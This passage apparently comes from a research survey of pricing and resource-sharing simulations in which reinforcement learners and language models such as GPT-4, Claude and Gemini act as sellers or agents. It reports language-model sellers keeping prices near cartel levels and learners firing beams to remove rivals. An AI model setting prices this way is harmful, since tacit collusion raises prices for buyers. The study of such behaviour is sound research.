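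With three sellers, the average index was about 0.25, and in 30% of sessions every seller ended up playing a best reply to the others. With four sellers, profits were lower still, and a sizeable share of price cuts became unprofitable only after about 100,000 rounds.

| Final profit index in the standard market | 2 sellers | 3 sellers | 4 sellers | 5 or more sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning (Calvano and colleagues) | 0.85 | 0.64 to 0.75 | 0.56 | Not tested |
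| Deep Q-network (Dawid and colleagues) | 0.96 | Close to 1 | Widely scattered | Close to 0 with 5 |
| Deep Q-network (Hettich) | High | Lower | Lower | About 0 by 7, unless redesigned |
| Soft actor-critic (Frick) | 0.30 | 0.25 | Lower | Not tested |

*By Fair Means or Foul* (Schlechtinger, Kosack and colleagues, 2024) reports that the number of sellers made no such difference. With either three or five sellers, PPO and deep Q-networks earned profits far above the paper's competitive benchmark, even when sellers could not see one another's prices. The sellers took turns, with one charging a low price while others charged a high one.

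Schlechtinger and colleagues' benchmark probably exaggerates the effect, though. It is one cent above cost in every version of the market, including those in which buyers do not all go to the cheapest seller. In one of their examples, a seller charging 1.01 earns 0.66 while two others charging 1.75 earn 12.46 each. Sellers in that market would have good reason to charge more than 1.01 even without colluding. Prices also stayed high in the version where all buyers go to the cheapest seller, which is harder to attribute to the benchmark, but profits there were lower and more variable. The study did not force any price cuts, so its results cannot show whether punishment played a part.

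An older exception is a 2008 study by Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak, whose Q-learners chose quantities instead of prices. Waltman and Kaymak reported output well below the Nash level for every number of sellers from two to six. Dawid and colleagues explain that the sellers tracked only their own output and their rivals' total, so each seller's Q-table did not grow with the number of rivals.

Together with Hettich's redesigned networks, this suggests that prices usually fall as sellers join because the incentive to cut prices grows and each program has more to learn. Better software would make learning less of an obstacle but leave the incentive unchanged. The incentive calculation is therefore a better guide to how the next program will behave in a market of five or seven sellers than a finding that today's program competes there.

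### Meeting the same rival again

In all these simulations, the same sellers face one another throughout. Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026) studied what happens when sellers' rivals change in *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*. They registered their hypotheses, main statistic and code before collecting the data for their main tests. This is rare in the field, and it prevented them from later choosing whichever analysis best supported their hypotheses.

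The experiment ran 16 copies of the standard two-seller market at the same time, with 33 possible prices. Four agents, A to D, played all the sellers. In the fixed arrangement, A always met B and C always met D. In the shuffled arrangement, a random draw re-paired the agents about every 50 rounds. Each agent had a small language model attached, but a Q-table determined its preferred price. The table grouped each seller's last price into only four ranges, making it much coarser than that of Calvano and colleagues, so a run could be as short as 8,000 rounds.

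Arslan and colleagues also varied whether agents could see their rival's prices and whether they could send messages. Five sets of runs in each of these four conditions gave 20 comparisons between fixed and shuffled partners. (The messages turned out to be useless: in a check, the agents wrote the same sentence whatever the market was doing.)

Keeping one partner raised the average profit index over training by 0.27 (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.35). The effect was positive in all 20 comparisons. A Q-learner with no language model attached also showed the effect in 25 further sets of runs.

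Prices rose even when neither agent could see the other's price. In that setting, an agent's strategy could not react to a price cut, so punishment was impossible. The profit index averaged 0.53 with a fixed partner and 0.23 with changing ones, and prices settled at 1.66 and 1.58. Both groups had started at 0.39, so profits rose with fixed partners and fell with changing ones. By the end of training, the gap had widened to 0.52. When prices were visible, the final gap was only 0.15, with an interval from −0.13 to 0.46. Much of the effect with visible prices seems to be that fixed partners raise their prices sooner. Arslan and colleagues decided to separate hidden and visible prices after seeing the data, so this comparison deserves less confidence than the main result.

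The hidden-price sellers were not colluding in the economists' sense, and most were not at an equilibrium. From 80% of the starting points tested for fixed pairs, a seller could have raised its profit immediately by cutting its price four steps, and its rival would not have responded. An investigator who looked only for retaliation would find nothing wrong, but Hartline's regret test, which checks whether sellers are passing up profitable price cuts, would flag most of these markets.

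### Separating punishment from competition

In the runs where prices were visible, Arslan and colleagues tested whether fixed partners also learned to punish. To address Dorner's objection, they subtracted the ordinary competitive response. After a pair had settled, they ran it forward twice, once undisturbed and once after forcing one seller to charge four steps less than its rival. They added up how much lower the rival's price was in the second run over 25 rounds. They calculated the same total for an imaginary seller that always chose the most profitable reply to the prices charged by the seller that had been forced to cut its price. They counted only the difference between the two totals as possible punishment.

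The largest raw response totaled 6.99 price steps. The imaginary seller accounted for 48% of that, leaving 3.61. In another condition, the same subtraction reduced a raw total of 5.16 to −2.04, so the rival responded less than an ordinary competitor would have.

The correction can also be too large, because if the rival does punish, the first seller keeps its price low for longer, which also increases the imaginary seller's response. The agents saw prices only in four broad ranges, so 43% of the forced cuts did not change what the rival saw. Among the cuts that the rival could see, ordinary competition still explained between a third and a half of the response.

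The registered test compared the corrected totals for fixed and changing partners. The estimated difference was 1.48, with an interval from −1.50 to 4.75. Arslan and colleagues had decided in advance that a difference of 4 would be large enough to matter, so the result is compatible with both no effect and an important one. They had expected only about an even chance of detecting an effect of that size. In the later runs with plain Q-learners, one version of the correction suggested that fixed partners punished more, but the other was inconclusive.

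Arslan and colleagues suspected that prices rise not through punishment but through spontaneous coupling, in which two learners' estimates rise together because they learn from the same rounds. They wrote down predictions before testing this. As predicted, shuffling partners had no effect when there were only two agents, since nobody's partner changed. It also had no effect on synchronous learners, which should not be able to couple. But only about half of the predictions were correct even in direction. Many of the results also fit a simpler explanation, which is that an agent that meets several rivals learns a reply to their average behaviour, which is more competitive.

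### The same effect in some language models

Arslan and colleagues then replaced the Q-learners with language models that had no training for the task and received their own last 30 rounds as text. When the prompt left out the rival's price, agents with fixed partners had a higher profit index than shuffled agents, which got a new partner every round. The difference was 0.38 for Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model from Alibaba, and 0.55 for the 14B version. A repeat with the 7B model gave 0.44.

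Most of this gap arose because the shuffled agents charged so little. The fixed pairs of the smaller model scored 0.46 to 0.48, not far above the 0.38 expected from random prices. Some of the gap came from histories that mixed several rivals. When each shuffled agent saw only its earlier rounds with its current partner, the gap fell by about half, to 0.23.

The effect did not hold across runs or models. With the rival's price in the prompt, the smaller Qwen model showed a gap of 0.22 in one batch of runs and 0.01 in the next. Mistral-7B scored about 0.97 and OLMo-2-7B about 0.84 whether or not they kept their partners. The experiments also cannot rule out punishment, because an agent could have calculated its rival's hidden price exactly from its own sales.

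### Large markets and platforms that choose partners

The number of sellers on a platform may not show how many rivals each one learns from. In further runs with plain Q-learners, giving each agent one permanent partner raised the profit index by 0.23 compared with full shuffling, while giving each about three raised it by only 0.05, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.17. The variety of rivals seems to have mattered more than how long each pairing lasted. The gap between fixed and shuffled partners was about the same in a pool of eight agents as in a pool of four. If this holds more widely, prices could still be high on a platform with a thousand sellers where each seller kept facing the same competitor.

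That is an extrapolation, because every market in the experiment had exactly two sellers at a time. Arslan and colleagues explicitly make no claim about markets with more sellers. A seller that faces the same 50 rivals in every round has partners that are both permanent and varied, and the experiment does not show which of those properties would matter more.

The results suggest that a platform that decides who competes with whom might be able to lower prices by shuffling sellers' competitors, without access to the sellers' software. Constant shuffling may not be necessary. Giving agents a 25% chance of a new partner at each re-pairing point, or about once every 200 rounds, was enough to bring prices down to the fully shuffled level. Shuffling is not possible where location determines the competitors, as with two petrol stations at the same junction. It also seems least effective where sellers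 can see one another's prices, as in most online shops. After a million rounds, fixed partners still had an advantage of 0.59 to 0.77 when prices were hidden, but only 0.08 to 0.22 when they were visible. Arslan and colleagues did not model the drawbacks of rotating partners for the platform or its users.

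## Simulations: reinforcement learners that share scarce resources

Unlike sellers, which can all gain by charging the same high price, agents that share a resource with limited capacity often need to act differently from one another. The standard example is economist Brian Arthur's 1994 bar problem, in which N people decide independently each week whether to go to a bar. In the version in *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026), anyone who stays at home gets 0, and anyone who goes gains U if at most L people come and loses C if more do.

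Suppose there are 100 people, the bar holds 60, and U and C are both 1. Any outcome in which exactly 60 people go is a Nash equilibrium, because a 61st would lose 1 by joining them, and the average payoff is 0.6. But identical agents have no basis for choosing which 40 of them should stay at home. If they all go with the same probability, the only equilibrium is at about 60%. Those who go then find the bar overcrowded half of the time, so the average payoff is 0.

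### Choosing a reward for 168 learners

A designer who controls all the agents can also choose the reward each one learns from. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, compared three rewards in a larger version of the problem. Each of 168 agents picks one of seven nights, and a night with x guests produces a total enjoyment of x × e^(−x/6). This peaks at six guests, so there are four times as many agents as would fill every night to its best size. The best plan sends six agents to each of six nights and the other 132 to the seventh, which then yields almost no enjoyment, for a total of 13.2 over the week.

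Every agent learned like a Q-learner without memory, keeping one estimate per night and exploring less over time. Only the reward differed:

| Reward each agent receives | Total enjoyment at week 2,000 | Weeks to reach the best total |
|---|---|---|
| An equal share of its night's enjoyment | 3.25 | Never; results worsened with learning |
| The whole group's enjoyment | 6.01 | 6,500 |
| The difference its own presence makes | 13.05 | Under 220 |

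Equal shares fail because they reward agents for crowding the good nights. Under the best plan, an agent on the seventh night receives almost nothing. If it joins six others on a good night, it receives 0.31, but those six lose a total of 0.34. Other agents have the same reason to move, so they end up spread evenly, with 24 on every night and each receiving 0.02. This is a tragedy of the commons, in which agents who each use a shared resource for their own gain leave everyone worse off.

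The group reward removes that conflict, since an agent gains only when the total rises. But 167 other agents also affect the total. If each of them disturbs it about as much as the agent's own choice does, their combined noise is about 13 times as large as the agent's own effect, because the noise grows with the square root of their number. Averaging it out would take roughly 167 times as many weeks as with a single other agent.

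The difference reward is the group's enjoyment minus what it would have been if the agent had stayed away and nobody else had changed nights. An agent that joins a good night as the seventh guest now receives −0.03, while one on the worthless night receives about 0 and so has no reason to move. The subtraction also cancels most of the noise, and the agent needs to know only the attendance on its own night.

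Wolpert and colleagues then varied the number of agents in a version where only one night had any value. Equal shares did badly at every size. The group reward worked well in small groups and less well in larger ones, while group size barely affected how the difference reward performed.

The subtraction assumes that other agents would have acted the same way without this one. Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, broke that assumption by giving some "leader" agents two followers each, who always attended the same night as their leader. Suppose a trio produces 1 if it attends night 1 and 0 if it attends night 0. The leader's reward for choosing night 1 is the trio's actual value minus its value with the leader moved to night 0 and the followers still on night 1. That split can never happen, but if the formula gives it a value of 2, the leader receives 1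 − 2 = −1 for the right choice and 0 for the wrong one. Wolpert and Tumer chose rewards that would cause this problem, and performance fell as the agents learned. It recovered fully once the program grouped agents whose attendance was correlated and calculated the difference made by each whole group.

The best plan also has a practical limit, because it leaves 132 agents with a worthless night. A single firm that owned all the agents could accept that, but separate owners would have a strong reason to go back to rewarding each agent for its own enjoyment.

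### Copying a successful neighbour

Copying spreads mistakes in cascades, but when room is limited, it can be harmful even if the copied agent was right. Lo, Chan and colleagues analyse a two-option variant of the bar problem in *Theory of enhanced performance emerging in a sparsely-connected competitive population*. In it, 101 agents repeatedly choose a side, and the smaller side wins. Each agent has two fixed rules for predicting the winning side and uses whichever has predicted better so far. These agents are simpler than reinforcement learners, but they also repeat what has worked.

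Up to 50 agents could win each round, but by the paper's calculation only about 39% of agents do, because many switch to a rule that has just done well and then lose together. Agents with two identical rules can't switch, and they win about half the time. Those with two opposite rules win about 31% of the time.

Lo and colleagues also let agents follow the best predictor among their neighbours in a random network. A few links raise the average success rate, because agents that switch too much can copy ones that don't. With many links, too many agents follow the same briefly successful rule, and the success rate falls. Following the second-best neighbour instead works better for a wide range of link numbers.

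### Replacing the agents with a distribution

Simulating every learner becomes expensive in a large population. Hu, Leung and colleagues (2020), in *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games*, track how many agents are in each state of learning instead of tracking individuals. Let x be what an agent has learned, such as its probability of going to the bar, and let p(x, t) be the density of agents at x at time t. If the learning rule moves an agent at x with speed v(x, t), then

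∂p/∂t = −∂(p × v)/∂x

The number of agents near x changes only as agents move in or out. Under one simple learning rule, an agent's x changes at a rate of x(1 − x) times the difference in reward between going and staying. If the reward for going is 0.5 higher, an agent at x = 0.5 moves up at a rate of 0.125, and one at x = 0.9 at only 0.045. The rewards depend on how many agents go, which follows from p, so a single equation replaces thousands of linked ones.

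Hu and colleagues compared the equation's predictions with simulations of 1,000 agents, using three learning rules and three games. In the bar game, the agents' average probability of going to the bar settled near its capacity of 60%. The equation's predictions also stayed close to the agents' behavior when the capacity dropped to 20% and later rose to 50%.

But the agreement concerns averages, and very different outcomes can have the same average of 60%. The bar is exactly full every night if 600 agents always go and 400 never do, but it is overcrowded on about half of all nights if all 1,000 go with a probability of 60%. The equation treats the population as infinite, which removes these random swings in attendance. It also assumes that all agents use the same learning rule with the same settings, that they are not connected in a network, and that no agent noticeably affects any other,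 which rules out punishing an individual. The bar also stays the same however many agents go, whereas overfishing one year leaves fewer fish for the next.

### When learners can remove a rival

In grid games, agents move around a small two-dimensional map, see only part of it, and have to learn both which strategy to choose and how to carry it out. Researchers call these games sequential social dilemmas if selfish play is tempting but leaves the group worse off. *SocialJax* (2025) is an evaluation suite for sequential social dilemmas.

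Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained two deep Q-networks in a game called Gathering. Agents collect apples, which are worth 1 point each and grow back after a delay. They can also fire a beam, and an agent hit twice is removed for a set time. Hits don't change either agent's score. The researchers varied the regrowth and removal times and measured aggression by how often the agents fired while both were present. After 40 million steps, agents fired much more often when apples were scarce or removal lasted longer.

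These agents attacked because removing a rival left more apples for them. They were not envious, since their reward counted only their own apples. More patient agents were more aggressive, because the benefit of firing arrives later. In the pricing simulations, patience had the opposite effect and kept prices high. Larger neural networks also made the agents more aggressive, apparently because aiming at a moving rival is harder to learn than collecting apples. In a second game, two wolves earned more by catching their prey together, and larger networks made them cooperate more, so greater ability helped the agents learn whichever behaviour was more complicated.

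The simulation shows that scarcity and a way to remove rivals are enough to produce aggression between selfish learners. It does not estimate how often deployed agents will behave this way, which depends on how scarce their resources are and whether they have anything like the beam. In the simulation, the experimenters chose both conditions.

### Twelve agents on a commons

In Gathering, apples always grow back. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017), regrowth depends on how many uncollected apples are nearby, so if agents strip an area, no apples grow back there for the rest of the 1,000-step episode. The 12 agents were again deep Q-networks, each rewarded only for its own apples. A hit from the beam removed an agent for 25 steps.

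One agent's score is a poor measure of how the group is doing, so Perolat and colleagues used four group measures. Efficiency is the total harvest per step. Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect apples. It is about 500 if they harvest evenly over the whole episode and 250 if they harvest evenly but stop halfway. Peace is the average number of agents not serving a time-out.

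For about 900 episodes, the agents harvested too poorly to deplete the apples much. They wandered around collecting the apples they found, and learned not to waste time on the beam. Then they became good at harvesting, and the stock of apples collapsed. At the worst point, the apples were gone about halfway through an episode, and the agents collected less than half as many as when they had moved at random. A single agent on a smaller map had learned to harvest sustainably, so agents could learn to plan ahead. But in the group of 12, when one agent held back, the others took most of the apples it left.

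After about 1,500 episodes, the harvest recovered and eventually slightly exceeded its original level. The agents had learned to fire at one another rather than to show restraint. They did so first when apples were scarce and later even when they were not, and the time-outs reduced the number harvesting at any moment. Harvests were much less sustainable when Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam. The peace measure fell throughout the recovery, which would have looked like cooperation if they had measured only efficiency and sustainability.

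In another experiment, only one of the 12 agents could fire. It drove the others out of a small territory, harvested sustainably there and typically collected more than any other agent. Inequality was also greater on maps whose layout made it easier to keep others out.

### Envy and guilt as rewards

The agents discussed so far were rewarded only for their own harvest. Hughes and colleagues added the envy and guilt terms from Fehr and Schmidt's formula to the rewards of five agents. The formula compares final payoffs, but these agents earn apples at different moments. Comparing rewards step by step would penalize an agent for envy whenever another agent ate an apple and it did not, even if both had eaten equally often.

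Each agent therefore has a running total e that fades with time:

new e = γλ × old e + current reward

Here γ is the discount factor and λ controls how quickly the total fades. All agents can see these totals. At every step, the program calculates envy and guilt from the gaps between them and subtracts both from the agent's reward.

If γλ is 0.95, an apple counts as 1 when an agent eats it and as 0.60 ten steps later. An agent that ate an apple ten steps ago is therefore 0.40 behind one that has just eaten one. With an envy weight of 5 and four other agents, envy lowers its reward by 5 × 0.40 / 4 = 0.50 at that step. The gap keeps counting at later steps, so the weights mean something different from Fehr and Schmidt's. Summed over all steps, one apple adds 20 to the total, so with a guilt weight of 0.05, the guilt over an apple that nobody else matches eventually adds up to 1, the value of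 the apple. An envy weight of 5 and a guilt weight of 0.05 gave the strongest results.

Hughes and colleagues tested the agents in two games. In Harvest, as in Perolat and colleagues' commons, apples grow back faster near other apples. In Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent leaves the orchard to clean a polluted river. In both games, agents can fire a beam that fines the target instead of giving it a time-out. Firing it reduces the user's reward by 1 and the target's by 50. Purely selfish agents did badly in both games.

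| | Guilt | Envy |
|---|---|---|
| Cleanup | Large improvement; two of the five agents clean regularly | No improvement |
| Harvest | Small improvement | Large improvement, even with one envious agent in five |

Guilt helped in Cleanup because cleaning produces apples for the agents that have fewer, which directly reduces the guilt of an agent that is ahead. However, most of the group had to feel this kind of guilt, or selfish agents exploited those that did. Envy gave agents a reason to fine others, but being fined does not teach an agent to clean the river.

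In Harvest, which requires agents to refrain from taking apples, envy can sustain cooperation by motivating agents to fine overuse. An agent that strips a patch gets ahead of the others, which gives an envious agent an immediate reason to fine it. The greedy agent learns to avoid overharvesting. Unlike in Perolat and colleagues' commons, a drop in the number of harvesters cannot directly explain this effect, because fined agents stay in the game.

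When Hughes and colleagues delayed the envy or guilt signal, its benefit disappeared. They conclude that the signal works as an early warning, because the stock collapses too late for a learner to connect the collapse with the apples it took.

Every fine destroys the value of 51 apples. The envious groups ate many more apples than the selfish ones, but lost much of that gain to fines.

Envy also responds to being behind, whether or not the agent ahead has overused the resource. In a separate two-player game, one agent started with half as many apples as the other and could press a button to remove the other's apples. Envious agents pressed it more than selfish ones, although they gained no apples by it and the richer agent had done nothing except start with more. In Harvest, the agents that were ahead were often the ones overusing the apples. If they were ahead because they were more skilled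 or had a better patch, I would expect envy to produce only waste.

Because this kind of envy depends on the average gap, it may also produce less punishment in larger groups. A single overuser who is 1 ahead lowers an envious agent's reward by 1.25 per step in a group of five but by only 0.05 in a group of 101, so it would provoke few fines in the larger group. Hughes and colleagues expect their method to scale to large populations, but they tested it with five agents.

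### Populations with mixed preferences

In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) asked whether a group does better if its members have different preferences. They gave each agent a target for how rewards should be divided, expressed as an angle. At 0° the agent wants everything for itself, at 45° it wants to earn as much as the others do on average, and at 90° it wants everything to go to the others. The further the actual division is from the target, the more the program subtracts from the agent's reward.

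They trained populations of 30 agents, drawing five at a time to play Cleanup or a version of Harvest with separate patches of apples. In some populations all agents had the same angle, and in others the angles varied around an average. These are the mean group returns:

| Average angle | Harvest, identical agents | Harvest, mixed agents | Cleanup, identical agents | Cleanup, mixed agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
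| 0° | 588 | Not tested | −10 | Not tested |
| 45° | 666 | 764 | 1 | 6 |
| 75° | Not tested | 1,168 | Not tested | 1,939 |
| 90° | 1,553 | Not tested | 564 | Not tested |

Mixed populations with an average angle of 75° did far better in Cleanup than any population of identical agents. But identical agents were not tested at 75°, so the advantage could come from the average angle rather than the mixture. Mixed and identical populations were both tested only at an average of 45°, where mixing made little difference compared with the variation between runs. Identical agents at 90° divided their rewards very unequally, with a few agents collecting most of the apples.

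McKee and colleagues left out angles below 0°, at which an agent wants others to have less, so their results do not cover mixtures that include spiteful agents. Each population had 30 members, but no agent ever shared a map with more than four others.

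## Experiments: language models that set prices

Language models can set prices in a market without first training in it, so they avoid the objection that Q-learners may need decades of hourly price changes before their prices settle. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) was the first study to test whether language models also keep prices high. It first checked that OpenAI's GPT-4 could find a profitable price as the only seller, then replaced the two Q-learners in the market of Calvano and colleagues with two copies of GPT-4.

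Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, describes the design in detail and repeats part of it. Each run lasted 300 rounds. The prompts included results from up to 100 earlier rounds, along with the seller's own plans and insights. Lee later adopted this format but covered only 20 rounds. The instructions made long-run profit the top priority and did not mention coordination or retaliation.

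Fish and colleagues compared two endings to these instructions. Both told the model to explore many pricing strategies. The cautious ending also told it not to do anything that undermines profitability. The exploratory ending allowed risky or aggressive prices and added that a seller usually sells more by charging less than its competitor. In 21 runs with each ending, prices and profits finished above the competitive level. Both were clearly higher with the cautious ending, where profits came close to what a single owner would earn and some prices exceeded what that owner would charge. Sellers with the cautious ending also had the information that lower prices sell more, so the exploratory ending did more than supply that fact.

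The sellers often mentioned avoiding a price war in their written plans, especially with the cautious ending. To test whether this concern affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned finished runs to an earlier round, replaced a seller's notes with text expressing concern about a price war, and had the model choose again. It chose higher prices than before. This is better evidence than the plans alone, because a model's stated reasons may not be the actual cause of its choice.

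There is less evidence that the sellers punished each other. According to the regression that Garra reports from the original paper, a seller with the cautious ending responded to a rival's 10-cent cut by lowering its own price about 1 cent in the next round. If the rival stayed at the lower price, the response would grow to about 2 cents. A seller that maximised only its current profit would cut by about 4 cents in this market, so the measured response is weaker than ordinary competition. The sellers' expectation of a price war may have kept prices high even though they responded only weakly to each other's cuts. However, a regression on everyday price changes could miss a harsh response to a large cut.

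### Four sellers and four models

Competitors may buy their pricing software from different companies. Lee therefore filled the four-seller market with different mixtures of Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and a model called DeepSeek Flash. Each was the cheapest model its provider offered, and Lee set reasoning, the text a model generates before answering, to the lowest level available. There were 11 compositions, with 20 runs of 200 rounds for each. These are the results for the last 50 rounds, in a market where the competitive price is 1.33 and a single owner would charge 2.05:

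| Sellers | Profit index | Average price | Runs that settled, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| 4 Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| 4 DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| 4 GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 1 |
| 2 Claude, 2 DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
| 2 Claude, 2 GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 3 |
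| 2 GPT, 2 DeepSeek | −0.11 | 1.55 | 2 |
| 1 of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

Claude sellers captured 79% of the extra profit available to a single owner, Gemini sellers 72%, DeepSeek sellers 24% and GPT sellers none. Rather than competing, the GPT sellers let prices drift to between 2.80 and 3.20 in 14 of their 20 runs. Under the demand formula, 93% of buyers purchase nothing at 3.00. In four of the Gemini runs, prices stayed at 3.00, where all four sellers had opened. The sellers described this as a stable cooperative outcome, although each was earning less than half the competitive profit. The DeepSeek average is misleading because half of the runs ended near the competitive price and half between 1.60 and 2.20.

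Lee expected mixing models to lower profits, since sellers should find it harder to predict a different model. The average profit index was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model markets, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Lee attributes the outcome to where prices start and when sellers stop adjusting them. Gemini sellers set the highest opening prices. During the first 30 rounds, Gemini and Claude sellers both responded to about half of all new undercuts by lowering their own prices. After that, Gemini sellers changed their price in only 8% of rounds and Claude sellers in 3%, so prices mostly stayed where they were. A market with two Gemini sellers therefore tended to settle at high prices. In a market with Claude and DeepSeek, prices started lower, and DeepSeek's frequent early cuts brought them down further.

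This pattern is more convincing than any single comparison. On Lee's main test, none of the seven mixing effects remains statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

In all seven mixed compositions, the average price was below the average for single-model markets of the same models. With one seller of each model, it was 1.41, compared with 2.08. Much of this difference is because prices in GPT-only and Gemini-only markets sometimes rose far above the single-owner price, which hurts both buyers and sellers. Excluding the four frozen Gemini runs, mixing Gemini with Claude or DeepSeek did not lower prices. Mixing therefore gave buyers some protection against runaway prices, but it did not stop models that settle on high prices in their own single-model markets from doing so when mixed.

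### The restless seller and the generous one

Only 11 of the 100 runs that included GPT settled, compared with 102 of the 120 without it. The GPT sellers' plans contained no profit calculations, only a rule to stay near the other prices and adjust when the gap grew too large. According to Lee, the other models treated the GPT sellers' small price changes as market signals and responded, which gave the GPT sellers new changes to follow.

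Part of this result follows from how "settled" is defined, however. A run counts as settled only if at most five of its last 50 rounds contain a noticeable price change by any seller. One seller that keeps changing its price can make a run fail this test, even if the other three never respond. The count therefore shows that prices kept changing, but not how much the changes spread from one seller to others.

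In mixed markets, DeepSeek sellers earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT sellers. Gemini did the most to raise the price but earned the least of the three models that profited from high prices. In markets with both Gemini and DeepSeek, Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek sellers 1.79. At those prices, the demand formula gives each Gemini seller 20% of the buyers and a profit of 0.167, and each DeepSeek seller 25% and a profit of 0.197, so Gemini's higher margin does not make up for its lost sales.

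A Gemini seller could have raised its profit by 12% by matching the price of 1.79, but after the first 30 rounds Gemini answered a new undercut with a cut of its own only 22% of the time. Economists call this pattern price leadership, in which one firm keeps the price high and its followers sell more by charging slightly less. An investigator who looks for the firm that profited most may therefore miss the one that raised the price.

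Lee calls these outcomes collusion, but the experiment had no forced price cuts and the late responses look weak. Many of the high prices may have lasted because the sellers stopped trying other prices, as in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*. The ranking of models will probably change with their next versions. Lee's results do not show how larger models, or the same models with more reasoning, would behave.

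### Differences in patience, data and algorithm

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, used a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length. They placed two sellers in the standard market and varied one difference between them at a time, with ten runs of up to 1,000 rounds for each. A run ended early if the two prices stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds.

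| The two sellers | Average price | Above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.80 | 22% |
| Both short-sighted | 1.47 | 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 10% |
| Both patient, one cannot see its rival's prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| One language model, one Q-learner that has stopped learning | 1.51 | 2% |
| One language model, one Q-learner that is still learning | 1.58 | 8% |
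| One large and one smaller language model | 1.78 | 21% |

Patience here means the discount factor stated in the prompt, which was either 0.95 or 0. The pairs with a Q-learner never met the 5% condition, so their figures are the lower of the two prices in the last round. These figures probably understate what buyers paid on average.

Theory predicts the effects of patience and data, since one seller that is short-sighted or cannot see its rival's price cuts can undo a high price. In the two-price game, the discount factor needed for high prices rises from about 0.2 to 0.71 if the rival notices only one cut in ten.

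Keppo and colleagues repeated some of these tests with GPT-5-mini, running each five times, and concluded that the pattern holds. Two patient sellers charged an average of 2.31. The average fell to 2.00 when one seller was short-sighted and to 2.09 when one could not see its rival's prices. All three averages are above the single-owner price of 1.92. If both sellers charged the average, the profit index would be about 0.15 at 2.31, 0.96 at 2.00 and 0.83 at 2.09. The differences between sellers lowered the price, as predicted, but moved it closer to the price a successful cartel would choose.

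The two short-sighted GPT-5-mini sellers charged 1.05, just above cost, and earned about a tenth of the competitive profit. A seller maximising only its current profit would charge much more. Apparently the model treated an instruction about patience as an instruction to price very low, so its behaviour is a poor test of the theory.

### What the seller gets to read

Keppo and colleagues found that what a seller knew about its rival affected the price. Bichler and colleagues found that how the program presented past results had a larger effect. They used Google's Gemini 3 Flash in a market where the seller with the lowest price makes all the sales, cost is 0.10 and buyers pay at most 0.36.

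In one version, the model read the raw record of up to 100 rounds, including its rival's prices, and set a new price every round. In the other, it read a summary of how much it had sold and earned at each of its prices, but did not see its rival's prices. It then gave a probability for each of 21 prices, and the program used these probabilities to draw its prices for the next 25 or 50 rounds. Prices stayed high when both sellers read raw records, leaving buyers with 15% of the surplus, but moved to the competitive region when both read summaries, leaving buyers with 95%.

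These versions differ in several ways, so Bichler and colleagues also changed individual features in the standard market, with five runs each. Having the model give probabilities instead of one price left prices at about the single-owner level. Hiding the rival's price and summarising the history each roughly halved the price index, which measures price on the same scale from competitive to single-owner. Doing both lowered it further, and the full summary version brought it to 0.13. Shortening the raw record did not lower prices.

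The sellers' notes suggest a reason. When the sellers saw raw records and their rival's prices, at least 96% of their notes discussed the rival, for instance whether a price cut would make it charge less later. When they saw summaries without those prices, at most 6% did. In such a summary, a high price that fails to sell looks like an ordinary bad choice, while in a raw record it can look like an offer that the rival has not yet accepted.

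Prices can stay high when only one of the two sellers reads summaries. In one run, a seller that read raw records faced a seller that read summaries and could not see its rival's price. The raw-record seller kept returning to high prices, and the summary seller learned from its own sales that high prices were profitable. The market price averaged 0.26 over the last 100 rounds, above the competitive region's upper limit of 0.126. The summary seller earned 71% of the joint profit by usually charging less than its rival. When it could see its rival's price, the market price was higher, at 0.356, and it earned 66%. Each of these results comes from a single run.

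More reasoning did not clearly lower prices either. Bichler and colleagues paired a raw-record seller with a summary seller, both running GPT-5.6 Terra. Without reasoning, both charged 0.36 in almost every round. With medium reasoning, the market price was still 0.34, but the raw-record seller took 96% of the profit. These were also single runs, but they suggest that Lee's high prices were not due only to switching reasoning off.

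Owners could prefer either version. The summary version earned 71–72% of joint profit over 2,000 rounds against each of four standard learning algorithms, mainly by undercutting them while they were still exploring. The raw-record version earned 63% in one run against one of them. But an algorithm that could calculate what every price would have earned priced slightly below the raw-record version's high prices and took 71% of their joint profit.

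### Where the experiments agree on differences between sellers

All three sets of experiments suggest that a seller that keeps its price high tends to earn less than a rival that charges slightly less. This is less obvious in the work of Keppo and colleagues, who describe the larger of two DeepSeek models as the price leader. In the run they analyse, the larger model charged less than the smaller one both early on (1.82 against 1.89) and at the end (1.75 against 1.80). If the leader is the seller with the higher price, as in Lee's study, then the smaller model was the leader and the result fits Lee's.

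There is also some agreement that using a model from another company, or one of a different size, does not reliably lower profits. Differences in goals or information had a clearer effect on prices. Keppo and colleagues call collusion fragile mostly because of these differences, so their conclusion conflicts less with Lee's than it first appears.

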